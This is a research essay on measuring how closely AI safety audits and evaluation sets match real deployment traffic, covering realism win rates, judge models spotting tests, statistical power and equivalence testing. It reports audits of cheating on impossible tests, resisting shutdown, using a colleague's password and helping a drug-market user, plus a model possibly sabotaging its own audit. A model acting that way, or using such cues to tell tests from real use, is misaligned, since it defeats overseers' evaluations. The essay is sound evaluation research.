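Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used pairwise comparison to score each test transcript. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairings in which a judge picks the test transcript as more realistic than a real one. It equals 1 minus the judge's accuracy, so its expected value is 50% when P = Q.

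One experiment used 50 Petri audits, ten in each of five scenarios. In each audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to fix code without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the audits, comparing each with 25 real Claude Code sessions. The audits' average win rate was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. By the pairwise formula, the lower bound on the distance fell from about 0.70 to 0.19.

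In a separate analysis of one scenario, the judge flagged audits with these resources less often for being "too clean" or for odd user behavior. It flagged them slightly more often for inconsistent tool results, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

These figures are less precise than 50 × 25 = 1,250 comparisons would suggest, because the audits cover only five scenarios and all 25 real sessions came from the first author. In effect, the study measures how much the audits differ from one researcher's coding work.

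A second reference set of 30 real transcripts contained ten Claude Code sessions, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten in which the user was vulnerable or in an unusual situation. When Kissane and colleagues compared these transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, a perfectly realistic audit about a harmful request could therefore score well below 50%. A fairer target is the win rate of real harmful conversations against the same references, just as the distance between two weeks of traffic is a fairer baseline than zero.

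Real codebases do little to improve an implausible scenario. In one audit, the model learned that it would be shut down and could try to prevent it. This scenario's win rate stayed near zero even with the borrowed resources. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the resources raised it only to 19.3%.

Suspicion caused by the task may distort a forecast of deployment behavior less than suspicion caused by the test environment. A model that finds every shutdown notice suspicious will also find a real one suspicious, so the test may still show how it would respond. This reasoning doesn't apply to suspicion caused by a fake error message, because the real case would not contain that message.

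### Optimising against a judge

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and let the tested model help make its own test more realistic. Before each move, the auditor writes four drafts. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft twice and suggests changes, and after each revision the copy picks the version that looks more like real use. The four final drafts then compete in pairs, and the auditor uses the winner.

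Across 149 scenarios, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 10% to 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 2% to 7%, and GPT-5.5 from 1% to 6%. Each model judged its own audits, so the differences between models partly reflect how good they are at spotting tests. GPT-5.5's improved win rate of 6% still implies a distance of at least 0.65.

An auditor may learn to produce audits that score better with one judge without being more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested for this on coding tasks, where they also placed the tested model inside a real agent program such as Claude Code. They had GPT-5.5 judge the audits made for Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those made for GPT-5.5. Both techniques still beat ordinary Petri audits, and combining them gave the highest win rate with either judge, though the size of the gains depended on the judge.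 This is good evidence that the gains don't come from a trick that works on only one model, but two large language models may both miss flaws that a trained classifier would catch.

Another experiment shows how selection can inflate a score. The auditor explored many versions of each audit, and the researchers kept the one with the highest win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen versions scored 25.8% on the comparisons used to select them, but only 17.6% on comparisons held back for checking. For Opus 4.8, the score fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% of ordinary audits, so the apparent gain was almost entirely luck.

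The tested model's advice can also make an audit more realistic by weakening the test. A judge scored how faithfully each audit followed its instructions, from 0 to 1, and the average for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Win rates still improved in scenarios where the auditor stayed close to its instructions, so weaker tests do not explain the whole gain. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use its role to sabotage the audit, though they saw no sign of this.

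More realistic audits sometimes found more harm. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.6 was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. When the system prompt said so openly, the model refused nine times. When the prompt read like one for ordinary shop software, the model searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, then stopped a turn later. The more realistic version was also subtler, so failure to recognise a test may not explain the change. On average, concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. In the earlier study, Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

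Win rates can rank the same methods differently depending on what they are compared with. In one set of coding tasks, audits inside the real agent program beat ordinary audits in 59.2% of direct comparisons. Against real sessions, however, they won 13.6% of comparisons, while ordinary audits won 15.8%. A developer who wants to know how close an evaluation is to deployment should therefore compare it with real transcripts, not just with an older evaluation.

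### Starting from a real session

An auditor can start from a real session instead of inventing a realistic setting. The LURE method (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) extend the idea to several turns. They cut a real coding session at a natural break and let an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering towards a situation in which the agent might exceed its instructions. In one scenario, the agent's own password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file.

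Lim and Neo checked the realism of 90 such audits, which continued ten real sessions with three models and three scenarios. A judge compared each audit with 30 other real sessions, ten of which contained known misbehaviour, so that the judge could not identify the audit by misbehaviour alone. The audits had a win rate of 0.42, about one percentage point below the 0.43 that the ten original sessions scored against the same references (95% confidence interval from 4.0 points below to 1.5 above). Audits that Petri built from scratch scored 0.29, so the judge could detect at least some simulations.

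The match is close partly because the judge also read the real beginning of each session. Differences between the ten sessions explained 92% of the variance in the audits' win rates, so the 90 audits give little more information than ten independent ones would. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that was also the auditor. Using a stronger judge that focused on the new turns would make the test harder, and so would using the tested models themselves as judges.

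A scan of 900 continuation audits for unprompted mentions of testing gave a similar result on a larger sample. No model said that it was in a test, and in five audits the model expressed uncertainty. The same scan flagged one of 100 real sessions. In two of the five audits, the model wondered whether a locked file was part of a test or whether an identifier that the auditor had invented was fake. The original sessions all came from Claude Code, but none of the three tested models was a Claude model, so a model might notice that it had not written the earlier turns, which the scan did not look for.

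## How large a difference can go unseen

When a test finds no difference between an evaluation set and deployment traffic, the developer needs to know how large a difference the test would probably have missed. That depends on the test's power, which the developer can calculate or measure before running the comparison.

### Sample size for a classifier test

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of ½ + ε on held-out inputs, half of them from each source. As before, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when accuracy on n independent inputs exceeds ½ + 1.645/(2√n). If P and Q differ, the observed accuracy varies around ½ + ε with a standard deviation of √(¼ − ε²)/√n. For 80% power, the threshold must lie 0.842 of these standard deviations below ½ + ε, because a normal variable exceeds that point 80% of the time. Solving for n gives

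n = [(1.645 + 0.842 √(1 − 4ε²)) / 2ε]²,

which is a rearrangement of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula. For a true accuracy of 52%, ε is 0.02 and n is about 3,900. When ε is small, n is close to 1.55/ε², so halving ε quadruples the sample.

The best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so the formula also gives the sample size needed to detect a given TV with that classifier.

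| Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy | Held-out inputs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 69% | about 40 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 620 |
| 0.04 | 52% | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 62,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | 6.2 million |

With 5,000 held-out inputs, a test has 80% power only if the true accuracy is at least about 51.8%, which requires a distance of at least 0.035. If prompts come in clusters, the counts in the table are effective sample sizes.

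Real classifiers fall short of the best possible accuracy and need training data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a trade-off in which more training data improves the classifier but leaves fewer inputs for the test. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, and a classifier reaches 51.5% accuracy after training on 2,000 of them and 52.5% after training on 8,000. The weaker classifier gives the better test, with 85% power against 72%, because it leaves 8,000 prompts for testing instead of 2,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this loss of data as a weakness of accuracy tests, along with their coarse right-or-wrong scoring.

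### One missing prompt in 1,000

In the earlier example, the evaluation set lacked a kind of prompt that made up one production prompt in 1,000, and even the best classifier had a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. The accuracy test needs about 6.2 million held-out prompts to detect this difference, nearly five times the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed. With 5,000 held-out prompts, its power is about 5.8%, barely above its 5% false-positive rate.

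The test is weak here because it counts guesses on every prompt, and nearly all prompts are of kinds both sources share. On 5,000 held-out prompts, chance moves the number of correct guesses up or down by about 35. The missing kind of prompt adds only 2.5 correct guesses on average.

Now suppose the developer named the missing kind of request in advance, for example requests in a particular dialect. It finds five such requests in 5,000 production prompts and none in 5,000 evaluation prompts. If they were equally common in both sources, each of the five would be equally likely to turn up in either sample. The probability that all five are production prompts would be (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03, so a one-sided test rejects equal frequency at the 0.05 level.

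The one-sided test is valid only if the developer decided beforehand to look for a shortage in the evaluation set. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, use a two-sided version, which also counts five against none in the other direction. This gives a p-value of 0.06, so the two-sided test needs six against none to reject. The problem is worse if the developer chooses the kind of prompt to test after reading the prompts, because among 5,000 production prompts a reader can almost always find five on some subject, such as beekeeping, that the evaluation sample happens to lack.

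Even the one-sided count detects the difference only 56% of the time. It requires at least five prompts of the missing kind in the production sample, which contains five on average. Raising the power to 80% takes about 6,700 prompts from each source, or 13,400 in all, compared with 6.2 million for the accuracy test.

The count's advantage over the accuracy test grows as the missing kind of prompt becomes rarer. If that kind's share is δ, the count needs about 6.7/δ prompts from each source, while the accuracy test needs about 6.2/δ² in all. At one prompt in 10,000, that is 67,000 from each source against 618 million in all. The accuracy test did much better on the normal distributions that Kim and colleagues studied, where using accuracy reduced efficiency by only a constant factor.

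A developer who already had the best classifier could avoid most of this loss with a permutation test. That classifier labels only the missing kind "deployment", so with fixed sample sizes the permutation test gives the same p-value as the count, about 0.03. But the developer would have to know the missing kind to build the classifier, and two or three examples in a training set are unlikely to reveal it.

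### Searching many categories

A developer who doesn't know which kind of prompt is missing can sort the prompts into many narrow categories and test each one. With 1,000 categories, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each to 0.00005. A category absent from one source must then appear at least 15 times in the other, instead of five, for the difference to be significant, since (½)¹⁵ is about 0.00003. For 80% power, the developer needs about 18,000 prompts from each source, only 2.7 times as many as when it knows which kind is missing.

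This works only if the missing kind of prompt has a category largely to itself. If it falls into a broader category with 50 other prompts in each sample, the counts are 55 and 50, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.35, and the shortage goes undetected.

A difference may also be spread over several categories, each too slight to reach the corrected threshold. Donoho and Kipnis designed their method, Higher Criticism, for this situation. It computes a p-value for each of N categories and sorts them from smallest to largest, with π₍ᵢ₎ as the i-th. It then finds the largest value of

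√N × (i/N − π₍ᵢ₎) / √[π₍ᵢ₎(1 − π₍ᵢ₎)]

among the smaller p-values. This measures whether too many categories have small p-values. If 30 of 1,000 categories have p-values of 0.01 or less, where chance would give about ten, the score at that point is about 6.4. Bonferroni could still fail to reject, because it uses only the smallest p-value.

Donoho and Kipnis compare the two methods in the limit of many categories. When every category has high counts, Higher Criticism can detect weaker differences than Bonferroni unless very few categories are affected. Applied directly to 1,000 categories, their formula gives a threshold of about six affected categories. There is therefore no reason to prefer Higher Criticism for detecting a single missing kind of prompt, but there might be for detecting a dialect that affects prompts on 20 subjects.

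### Tests for any difference at all

Instead of looking for a few unusual categories, a developer could try to detect every difference above a certain size. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how much data this takes. Let k be the number of categories, and let ε now stand for the sum of the absolute differences in their shares, which is twice the total variation distance. To tell P = Q from any difference of at least ε, with a success rate of at least two-thirds, a test needs a sample of the order of

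max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε²).

For 1,000 categories and a total variation distance of 0.001, this comes to 7.9 million samples. The theorem leaves out a constant multiplier, so this figure indicates only the rough scale and is not precise enough for planning. At distances this small, halving the distance quadruples the required sample size, and using 100 times as many categories multiplies it by ten.

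The result is a *minimax* bound, which describes the best guarantee a test can give against the hardest difference of that size. In one hard case, all 1,000 categories start with equal shares, then half grow by 0.2% and the other half shrink by 0.2%. If h stays the same within each category, this change can raise the harm rate by at most 0.2% of its current value. When a kind of prompt is missing from the evaluation set, a difference at the same distance has no such limit, because the harm rate on the evaluation set could be zero while the model fails on every missing prompt. The minimax guarantee therefore requires millions of prompts largely because it must cover differences that matter little for safety.

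The test that Chan and colleagues use to reach this bound also shows how a general test can miss a rare kind. With X production prompts and Y evaluation prompts in a category, it adds up

[(X − Y)² − X − Y] / (X + Y)

over all the categories. Each term averages zero if the shares are equal. A category with five against none contributes (25 − 5)/5 = 4. With 5,000 prompts on each side spread over 1,000 categories, chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 42. The same five prompts that gave a p-value of 0.03 in the targeted count disappear in the noise from the other 999 categories. Donoho and Kipnis make the same point in general terms: tests that are optimal against all differences of a given size lack power against rare ones.

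### Why every test has blind spots

In *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, Janssen (2000) proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for differences near the edge of what the data can reveal. He treats each way two distributions can differ as a direction. For example, longer prompts might be one direction and more Portuguese another. Directions are *orthogonal* when, roughly, evidence about one gives no evidence about the others. Any test can have high power in only a limited number of orthogonal directions, and in the rest its power is close to the significance level. Janssen states the result for comparing one sample with a known distribution, but the limiting model he uses also covers comparing two samples.

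The proof gives each test a fixed budget. Let α be the significance level, and consider M orthogonal departures of equal size A, where A grows with both the strength of the departure and the amount of data. If m is the test's lowest power among them, then

M(m − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^A − 1).

With α = 0.05 and departures just large enough that a one-sided test aimed at any one of them would have 80% power, A is about 6.2 and the right-hand side is about 23. A single test can then have 80% power in at most 40 of these directions, since 0.75² × 41 is more than 23. A test with equal power in 1,000 directions can have at most about 20% in each, and with 10,000 directions the limit is less than 10%. An actual test may have less power than these limits allow.

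More data helps a test detect any particular difference. Many general tests are *consistent*, which means that their power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the sample grows. But at every sample size there are smaller differences that a test can only just detect, and the same limit on its power applies to them.

Janssen advises statisticians to find out which kinds of difference their tests detect best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares a numerical feature in two samples by finding the largest gap between the shares of each that fall below the same value. It is most sensitive to changes in the median. A developer who used it to compare prompt lengths would have a good chance of noticing that real prompts are generally longer, but could easily miss a few extremely long ones.

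Kernel tests can also lose power as the number of features grows. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* argues that earlier experiments made these tests look better than they were. Some of those experiments shifted the average of every feature, so each added feature brought more evidence of a difference. A fairer comparison keeps the total evidence constant, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normal distributions, this means shifting one feature and letting the others add only noise. In such simulations, the power of the MMD test fell as features were added, whatever the bandwidth.

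Suppose a developer compares two normally distributed samples by the squared distance between their averages, which is roughly what MMD measures with a wide kernel. If only one feature has shifted, the developer needs about five times as much data with 100 features as with one to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

The paper presents worked cases rather than a general theorem, and leaves a complete answer to future work. Prompt embeddings may also behave differently from its examples, because a change of subject or language tends to change many of an embedding's numbers at once. The developer therefore has to measure power on its own data.

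### Planting known differences

To measure power, the developer creates a difference of known size in real traffic and counts how often the test finds it. A check for a missing kind could run as follows:

1. Choose a kind of prompt that the developer can identify in production traffic, such as conversations with a user in crisis.
2. Split the users at random into two groups, and draw a sample of prompts from each.
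3. Remove every prompt of the chosen kind from one sample and replace them with other prompts. Adjust the other sample so that the kind makes up a chosen share, such as 1%.
4. Run the whole procedure, including feature extraction, any classifier training and the permutation test.
5. Repeat with new random splits. The share of runs in which the test rejects is its estimated power.

The developer then varies the planted share and the sample size. It should also run the procedure with nothing planted. A test at the 0.05 level should then reject in about 5% of runs, and a much higher rate suggests a mistake, such as shuffling prompts individually when they come in clusters. With 400 independent runs, an estimate of 80% power has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The pool of traffic should be much larger than each sample, because otherwise the runs reuse the same prompts and are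 less independent than they seem.

*Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) used this approach to check a machine-learning model that simulates which black-hole mergers detectors pick up. It split its reference data in two and, in one part, shifted one of 13 measurements, widened its spread or made it correlate with another. For two of its four tests, it repeated the comparison 400 times at each sample size to find the smallest sample that would detect a change of a tenth of a standard deviation 95% of the time. The other two tests were too slow to repeat so often, so it used formulas instead. By one formula, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many samples. The paper calls too small a sample the more dangerous mistake because it risks accepting a bad model.

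Rabanser and colleagues also planted changes in images, usually altering 10%, 50% or all of the new data. Even 10% is 100 times the share in the missing-prompt example, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how often a test would catch such a rare difference. To find out whether a test would catch a difference that affects one prompt in 1,000, a developer has to plant changes at that rate.

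The planted prompts should be real ones where possible. If a language model writes them, the test may detect the model's style and appear more powerful than it is. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts that the developer planted. A test that finds missing Portuguese prompts 95% of the time may rarely find missing attacks that look like ordinary homework, so the developer should plant several kinds, including some that the test's features are likely to represent badly.

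### Power calculated from the result

Some researchers calculate power only after a test has failed to reject, treating the observed difference as the true one. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists this "observed power" as a common reporting error. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power* that it adds nothing to the p-value, which completely determines it. For a one-sided test based on a normal statistic, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and larger p-values give lower power.

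In the earlier comparison of 300 programming prompts with 340, the test had about a 48% chance of detecting a true gap of four percentage points. But four points was also the observed gap, so the developer could have calculated the 48% from the p-value of 0.055 alone.

Observed power can also mislead readers about which result better supports "no difference". Correcting that comparison for repeated users raised the p-value to 0.30, which corresponds to an observed power of about 18%. The uncorrected result has the smaller p-value, so it is stronger evidence against equality. But it also has higher observed power, so someone who took high observed power as support for "no difference" would draw the opposite conclusion.

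Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) cautions that this criticism does not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. For instance, a developer can run a planted-difference check after collecting the data and still learn what the test can usually detect, because the size of the planted difference does not come from the result.

Hoenig and Heisey warn against treating a difference as ruled out because the test had high power to detect it. In their example, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 is not quite significantly different from zero. The test had 97% power against a true value of 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data do not rule out 4. They recommend reporting the confidence interval. For the programming prompts, if they are independent, the interval runs from 0.1 percentage points fewer in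 production to 8.1 points more.

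## What a failure to find a difference certifies

Suppose a developer compares its evaluation set with last month's traffic, gets a p-value of 0.30 and reports no significant difference. This result shows only that the test statistic, with this representation and sample size, was too small to reject P = Q at the chosen level. It does not show that P = Q is probable, and it does not limit how far apart P and Q could be.

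A test that finds no difference does not establish that P = Q. Wellek (2021), in *Testing for goodness rather than lack of fit of continuous probability distributions*, points out that treating it as if it did leaves the risk of wrongly accepting equality uncontrolled. The usual workaround is to raise the significance level from 0.05 to 0.10, which makes equality easier to reject, but this helps only a little. If programming makes up 30% of evaluation prompts and 40% of real ones, a test with 50 prompts on each side misses the difference about 82% of the time at the 0.05 level and about 72% at 0.10.

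### Finding nothing by looking badly

A developer that wants to report no difference can collect few prompts, choose features that leave out most of the text, or use an inaccurate labelling model. A developer can also make these choices without bad intent, because small samples and crude features take less work. Cleaning the data can also hide a difference, because dropping garbled, very long or multilingual inputs from both samples removes many of the places where they differ.

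Sloppy measurement in a drug trial blurs the difference between two drugs, which makes it harder for a company to show that its drug is better but easier to show that it is just as good. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect differences that exist. It warns that doubts about assay sensitivity can make an equivalence result uninterpretable, and advises against analysing only the patients who followed the protocol.

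The most direct way to check whether a drug trial could have detected a difference is to include a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the trial finds no difference between the established drug and the placebo, its failure to find one between the two drugs means little. A developer can likewise compare its traffic with a third sample that differs from it by a known amount, such as one with the planted differences described earlier, and publish that result alongside the result for the evaluation set.

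### A large enough sample always rejects

More data makes a test less likely to miss a real difference. But no two real collections of prompts have exactly the same distribution, so with a large enough sample the test will reject the hypothesis that they match, even when the difference is trivial. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* gives this problem and low power as reasons why an ordinary test can't establish that two distributions are practically the same.

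OpenAI's published figures show how this happens. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.38% of about 300,000 real transcripts and 5.12% of about 224,000 simulated ones. If the transcripts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0538 × 0.9462/300,000 + 0.0512 × 0.9488/224,000) ≈ 0.00062,

or 0.062 percentage points. The gap of 0.26 points is about 4.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.00003. With 10,000 transcripts on each side, the same two percentages would be 0.8 standard errors apart and the p-value would be about 0.41. The gap is equally small in both cases, and only the amount of data decides whether the developer reports a difference.

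The transcripts may not be independent, because some probably come from the same users. A design effect above about 4.5 in both samples would make the gap non-significant. But the simulated rates were also lower for spontaneous mentions of alignment tests and for metagaming, by roughly four and five standard errors respectively if the transcripts are treated as independent, so some real difference is likely. Williams and colleagues call the rates similar, which is fair for a gap of a quarter of a percentage point, but they set no threshold for calling them dissimilar.

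### Reversing the burden of proof

An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the true difference is at least Δ (the *equivalence margin*). The developer has to collect enough evidence to reject it, so having too little data now makes the developer less likely to show that the difference is smaller than Δ.

The method grew out of the approval of generic drugs, where a manufacturer has to show that its version reaches the bloodstream to the same extent as the original. For years the standard practice was to declare two versions equivalent if an ordinary test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect one that mattered. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that a more precise study can fail this rule when a less precise one passes. In one of his examples, a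 difference of up to 20 units is acceptable and a study observes a difference of 10. The drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6, but not if it is 2, because the difference is then significant.

The rule's error rate also differs from what its users assumed. When the true difference is exactly 20, the drugs are not equivalent, and the chance of declaring them equivalent depends on the study's precision. That chance can reach 6% in a study with about 12 patients and approach 20% as studies get larger. In very precise studies it falls to almost zero, but so does the chance of recognising that drugs with a small, nonzero difference are equivalent.

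Schuirmann compared this rule with the *two one-sided tests* procedure:

1. Fix the margin Δ before seeing the data.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower, at the 0.05 level.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is +Δ or higher, also at the 0.05 level.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject.

Running two tests requires no correction. The true difference can't be both below −Δ and above +Δ, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true, and falsely declaring equivalence requires rejecting that one. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. In Schuirmann's example, the interval runs from about −0.9 to 20.9 for the imprecise study, which crosses the limit of 20, and from 6.4 to 13.6 for the precise study. The procedure therefore declares equivalence only for the precise study, which reverses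 both of the old rule's conclusions.

The 90% interval for the gap between OpenAI's two detection rates runs from 0.16 to 0.36 percentage points. The rates are therefore equivalent within a margin of 0.5 points, even though they differ significantly. The data do not establish equivalence within 0.3 points. In the earlier comparison, 300 of 1,000 prompts in one sample and 340 of 1,000 in the other were about programming, and the 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points. Those samples are too small to show either a difference at the 0.05 level or equivalence within five points, so the developer should report the result as inconclusive.

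Showing equivalence within a narrow margin requires a large sample. If 30% of prompts in both the evaluation set and deployment traffic concern programming, a developer needs about 1,400 independent prompts from each for an 80% chance of showing that the two shares differ by less than five percentage points. For a margin of two points, the developer needs about 9,000 from each.

### Equivalence of whole distributions

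These examples each compare a single number. To test whether two whole distributions are equivalent, a developer also has to choose how to measure the distance between them. The margin is then the largest distance the developer will tolerate.

Wellek does this for one numerical feature and a known reference distribution. The distance is the largest gap, at any value, between the shares of the two distributions that fall below it. When the data follow the reference, 50 observations are enough to establish a fit within 0.20 in 97% of cases. With a margin of 0.10, the rate falls to 29% for 50 observations, and reaching 97% again takes 200. The test is the most powerful possible if, as Wellek assumes, any departure from the reference has one particular mathematical shape. Real prompt lengths could depart from a reference in many other ways, and the guarantee would not cover those.

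*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* drops that assumption and uses MMD. The null hypothesis is that MMD(P, Q) is at least θ. Write P̂ and Q̂ for the samples from deployment and evaluation. By the triangle inequality,

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

The developer can compute the middle term. The outer two are sampling errors, whose likely size the developer can estimate with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample from each original sample, with replacement, and measures the distance between the two. If η is the estimated 95th percentile of the sum of the two errors, then MMD(P̂, Q̂) + η is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the true MMD. The developer declares equivalence if this bound is below θ.

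A second version replaces the bootstrap with a normal approximation. It has more power, but the approximation gets worse as P and Q get closer, so a small margin leads to too many false findings of equivalence. In an experiment on images of the handwritten digit 1, with varying numbers of 3s mixed in, the normal version produced too many such findings and the bootstrap version did not. A developer with a small margin should therefore use the bootstrap, despite its lower power.

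Even a valid MMD test can declare equivalence when a rare kind of prompt is missing. In the earlier example P = 0.999 Q + 0.001 R, the difference between the mean embeddings of P and Q is only 0.001 times the difference between those of R and Q. With a kernel that runs from 0 to 1, MMD(P, Q) is at most about 0.0014, however strange the missing prompts are. With 5,000 prompts on each side and an average similarity of 0.5, the two sampling errors alone add up to about 0.02. Any margin the developer could hope to meet is therefore at least 14 times as large as the difference it would need to rule out.

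### A classifier at 50.5%

A developer can also turn a classifier's accuracy into an upper confidence bound. Suppose a classifier identifies the source of 1,010 out of 2,000 independent held-out inputs, half of them from each source. Its accuracy is 50.5%, and an ordinary test comes nowhere near rejecting (p = 0.33). The one-sided 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is

0.505 + 1.645 × √(0.25/2,000) ≈ 0.523.

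This is more informative than "no significant difference". If A is the set of inputs that the classifier labels "deployment", then P(A) − Q(A) is at most 2 × 0.523 − 1, or about 0.047.

But that limit applies only to one classifier and one set of inputs. It does not limit total variation distance, because another classifier or other features might separate the two sources, as in the earlier example of long pasted reports. Testing on more held-out inputs does not solve this problem. With about 27,000 of them and exactly half classified correctly, the upper limit on accuracy would fall to 50.5%, but a different classifier trained on the same prompts might still reach 70%.

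An upper bound on total variation distance must hold for every set of inputs at once. Without further assumptions, a developer can get such a bound only by sorting inputs into a limited number of categories, and the bound then doesn't cover differences within a category.

### Tolerant testing

Even when prompts are sorted into categories, showing that P and Q are close can take a great deal of data. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common categories and the developer samples 5,000 prompts from each source. Even if P = Q exactly, the total variation distance between the two samples will average about 0.25 by chance. Reducing that average to 0.02 would take about 800,000 prompts from each source.

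The sample sizes that Chan and colleagues worked out, described in the previous section, look much more favourable, and acceptance by such a test is good evidence that the distance is below ε. But acceptance is guaranteed with high probability only when P and Q are exactly equal. A developer whose evaluation set is very close to its traffic, but not identical, has no assurance that the test will accept.

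*Tolerant testing* repairs this by allowing for small differences. The test has to accept whenever the distance is at most ε₁ and reject whenever it is at least ε₂, each with high probability. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out what this costs for k categories, with distance again measured as twice the total variation distance. When both distributions are unknown, the sample has to be of the order of

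max(k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε₂²) + k × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

The first part is the number of samples that Chan and colleagues found. The second is the number of extra samples needed to tolerate small differences, and the true number may be lower by a factor of up to log k. Suppose a developer wants to reject total variation distances of 0.10 or more (ε₂ = 0.2). The table compares a test that is only required to accept exact equality with one that must also accept any distance up to 0.05 (ε₁ = 0.1).

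| Categories | Accepts only exact equality | Accepts distances up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,800 to 7,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 85,000 | 540,000 to 6.3 million |

The formula leaves out constant factors, so these numbers are useful only for comparing one case with another. With a thousand categories, tolerance multiplies the required sample size by between 2 and 8. With a million, which is closer to the variety of real text, the factor is between 6 and 74.

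The sample needed for an exact test grows more slowly than the number of categories, because the test only has to detect a difference and doesn't have to estimate each category's share. A test that separates a distance of 0.05 from one of 0.10 nearly has to estimate the distance itself. Valiant and Valiant showed that when the smaller distance is half the larger, the sample has to grow almost in proportion to the number of categories k, as k/log k.

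Tolerating a very small difference does not make the test much harder. In the 1,000-category case, the second part of the formula stays below the first until the tolerated total variation distance reaches about 0.017. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, found the same pattern in several other statistical settings, and that the choice of statistic matters. In a model with d normally distributed measurements, the popular chi-squared statistic, which adds up squared deviations, tolerates much less misfit than a sum of absolute deviations, although both are equally good at testing for an exact match. The ratio between the two tolerances grows as d^(1/4), so with 10,000 measurements it is about ten.

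All of these figures are for the worst case. Canonne and colleagues show that smaller samples are enough when one distribution is known and a few categories hold most of its probability. A developer who compares 20 broad topics can use a few thousand prompts to show that the two sets have similar mixes of those topics, but not that they are similar in other ways.

### Who sets the margin

Every equivalence test depends on a margin that can't be derived from statistics. Schuirmann wrote that the margin should be chosen by experts in pharmacology and medicine "(not by the statistician!)". The European Medicines Agency says it should be based on knowledge of the disease and patients' experiences, and recommends asking outside experts or patient representatives when evidence is limited.

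For an evaluation set, the corresponding judgement is how much error in the predicted harm rate is acceptable when deciding whether to release. The people accountable for the release should make this judgement, preferably with someone who has no stake in the launch date. They then have to translate the acceptable error into a distance between inputs, which the next section covers. The distance between two ordinary weeks of traffic is a useful second reference point because it shows how much traffic normally varies, but a normal amount of variation isn't necessarily safe.

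The margin for a test on past traffic should also allow for later changes in traffic. The European agency asks for a stricter margin when conditions may have changed since the older trials a comparison relies on. Suppose a developer can tolerate a total variation distance of 0.12 between its evaluation set and future traffic, and expects traffic to shift by up to 0.05 at launch. To guarantee this tolerance by the triangle inequality, the distance between the evaluation set and last month's traffic must be at most 0.07.

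Whether a margin is absolute or a ratio matters as much as its size. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the two rates would pass an equivalence test with any absolute margin that anyone is likely to propose. But the real rate was 2.6 times the simulated one, with a 90% interval from about 1.7 to 3.9, so they would fail a test that allows a factor of 1.5. A ratio is more sensible for rare harms, which are usually the ones that matter most in a safety evaluation.

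*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes what can go wrong when researchers choose the margin after seeing the data. A researcher who sees a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.5 can set the margin at 0.51 and declare equivalence. Someone who always chooses the margin this way will always declare equivalence, whether or not it is true.

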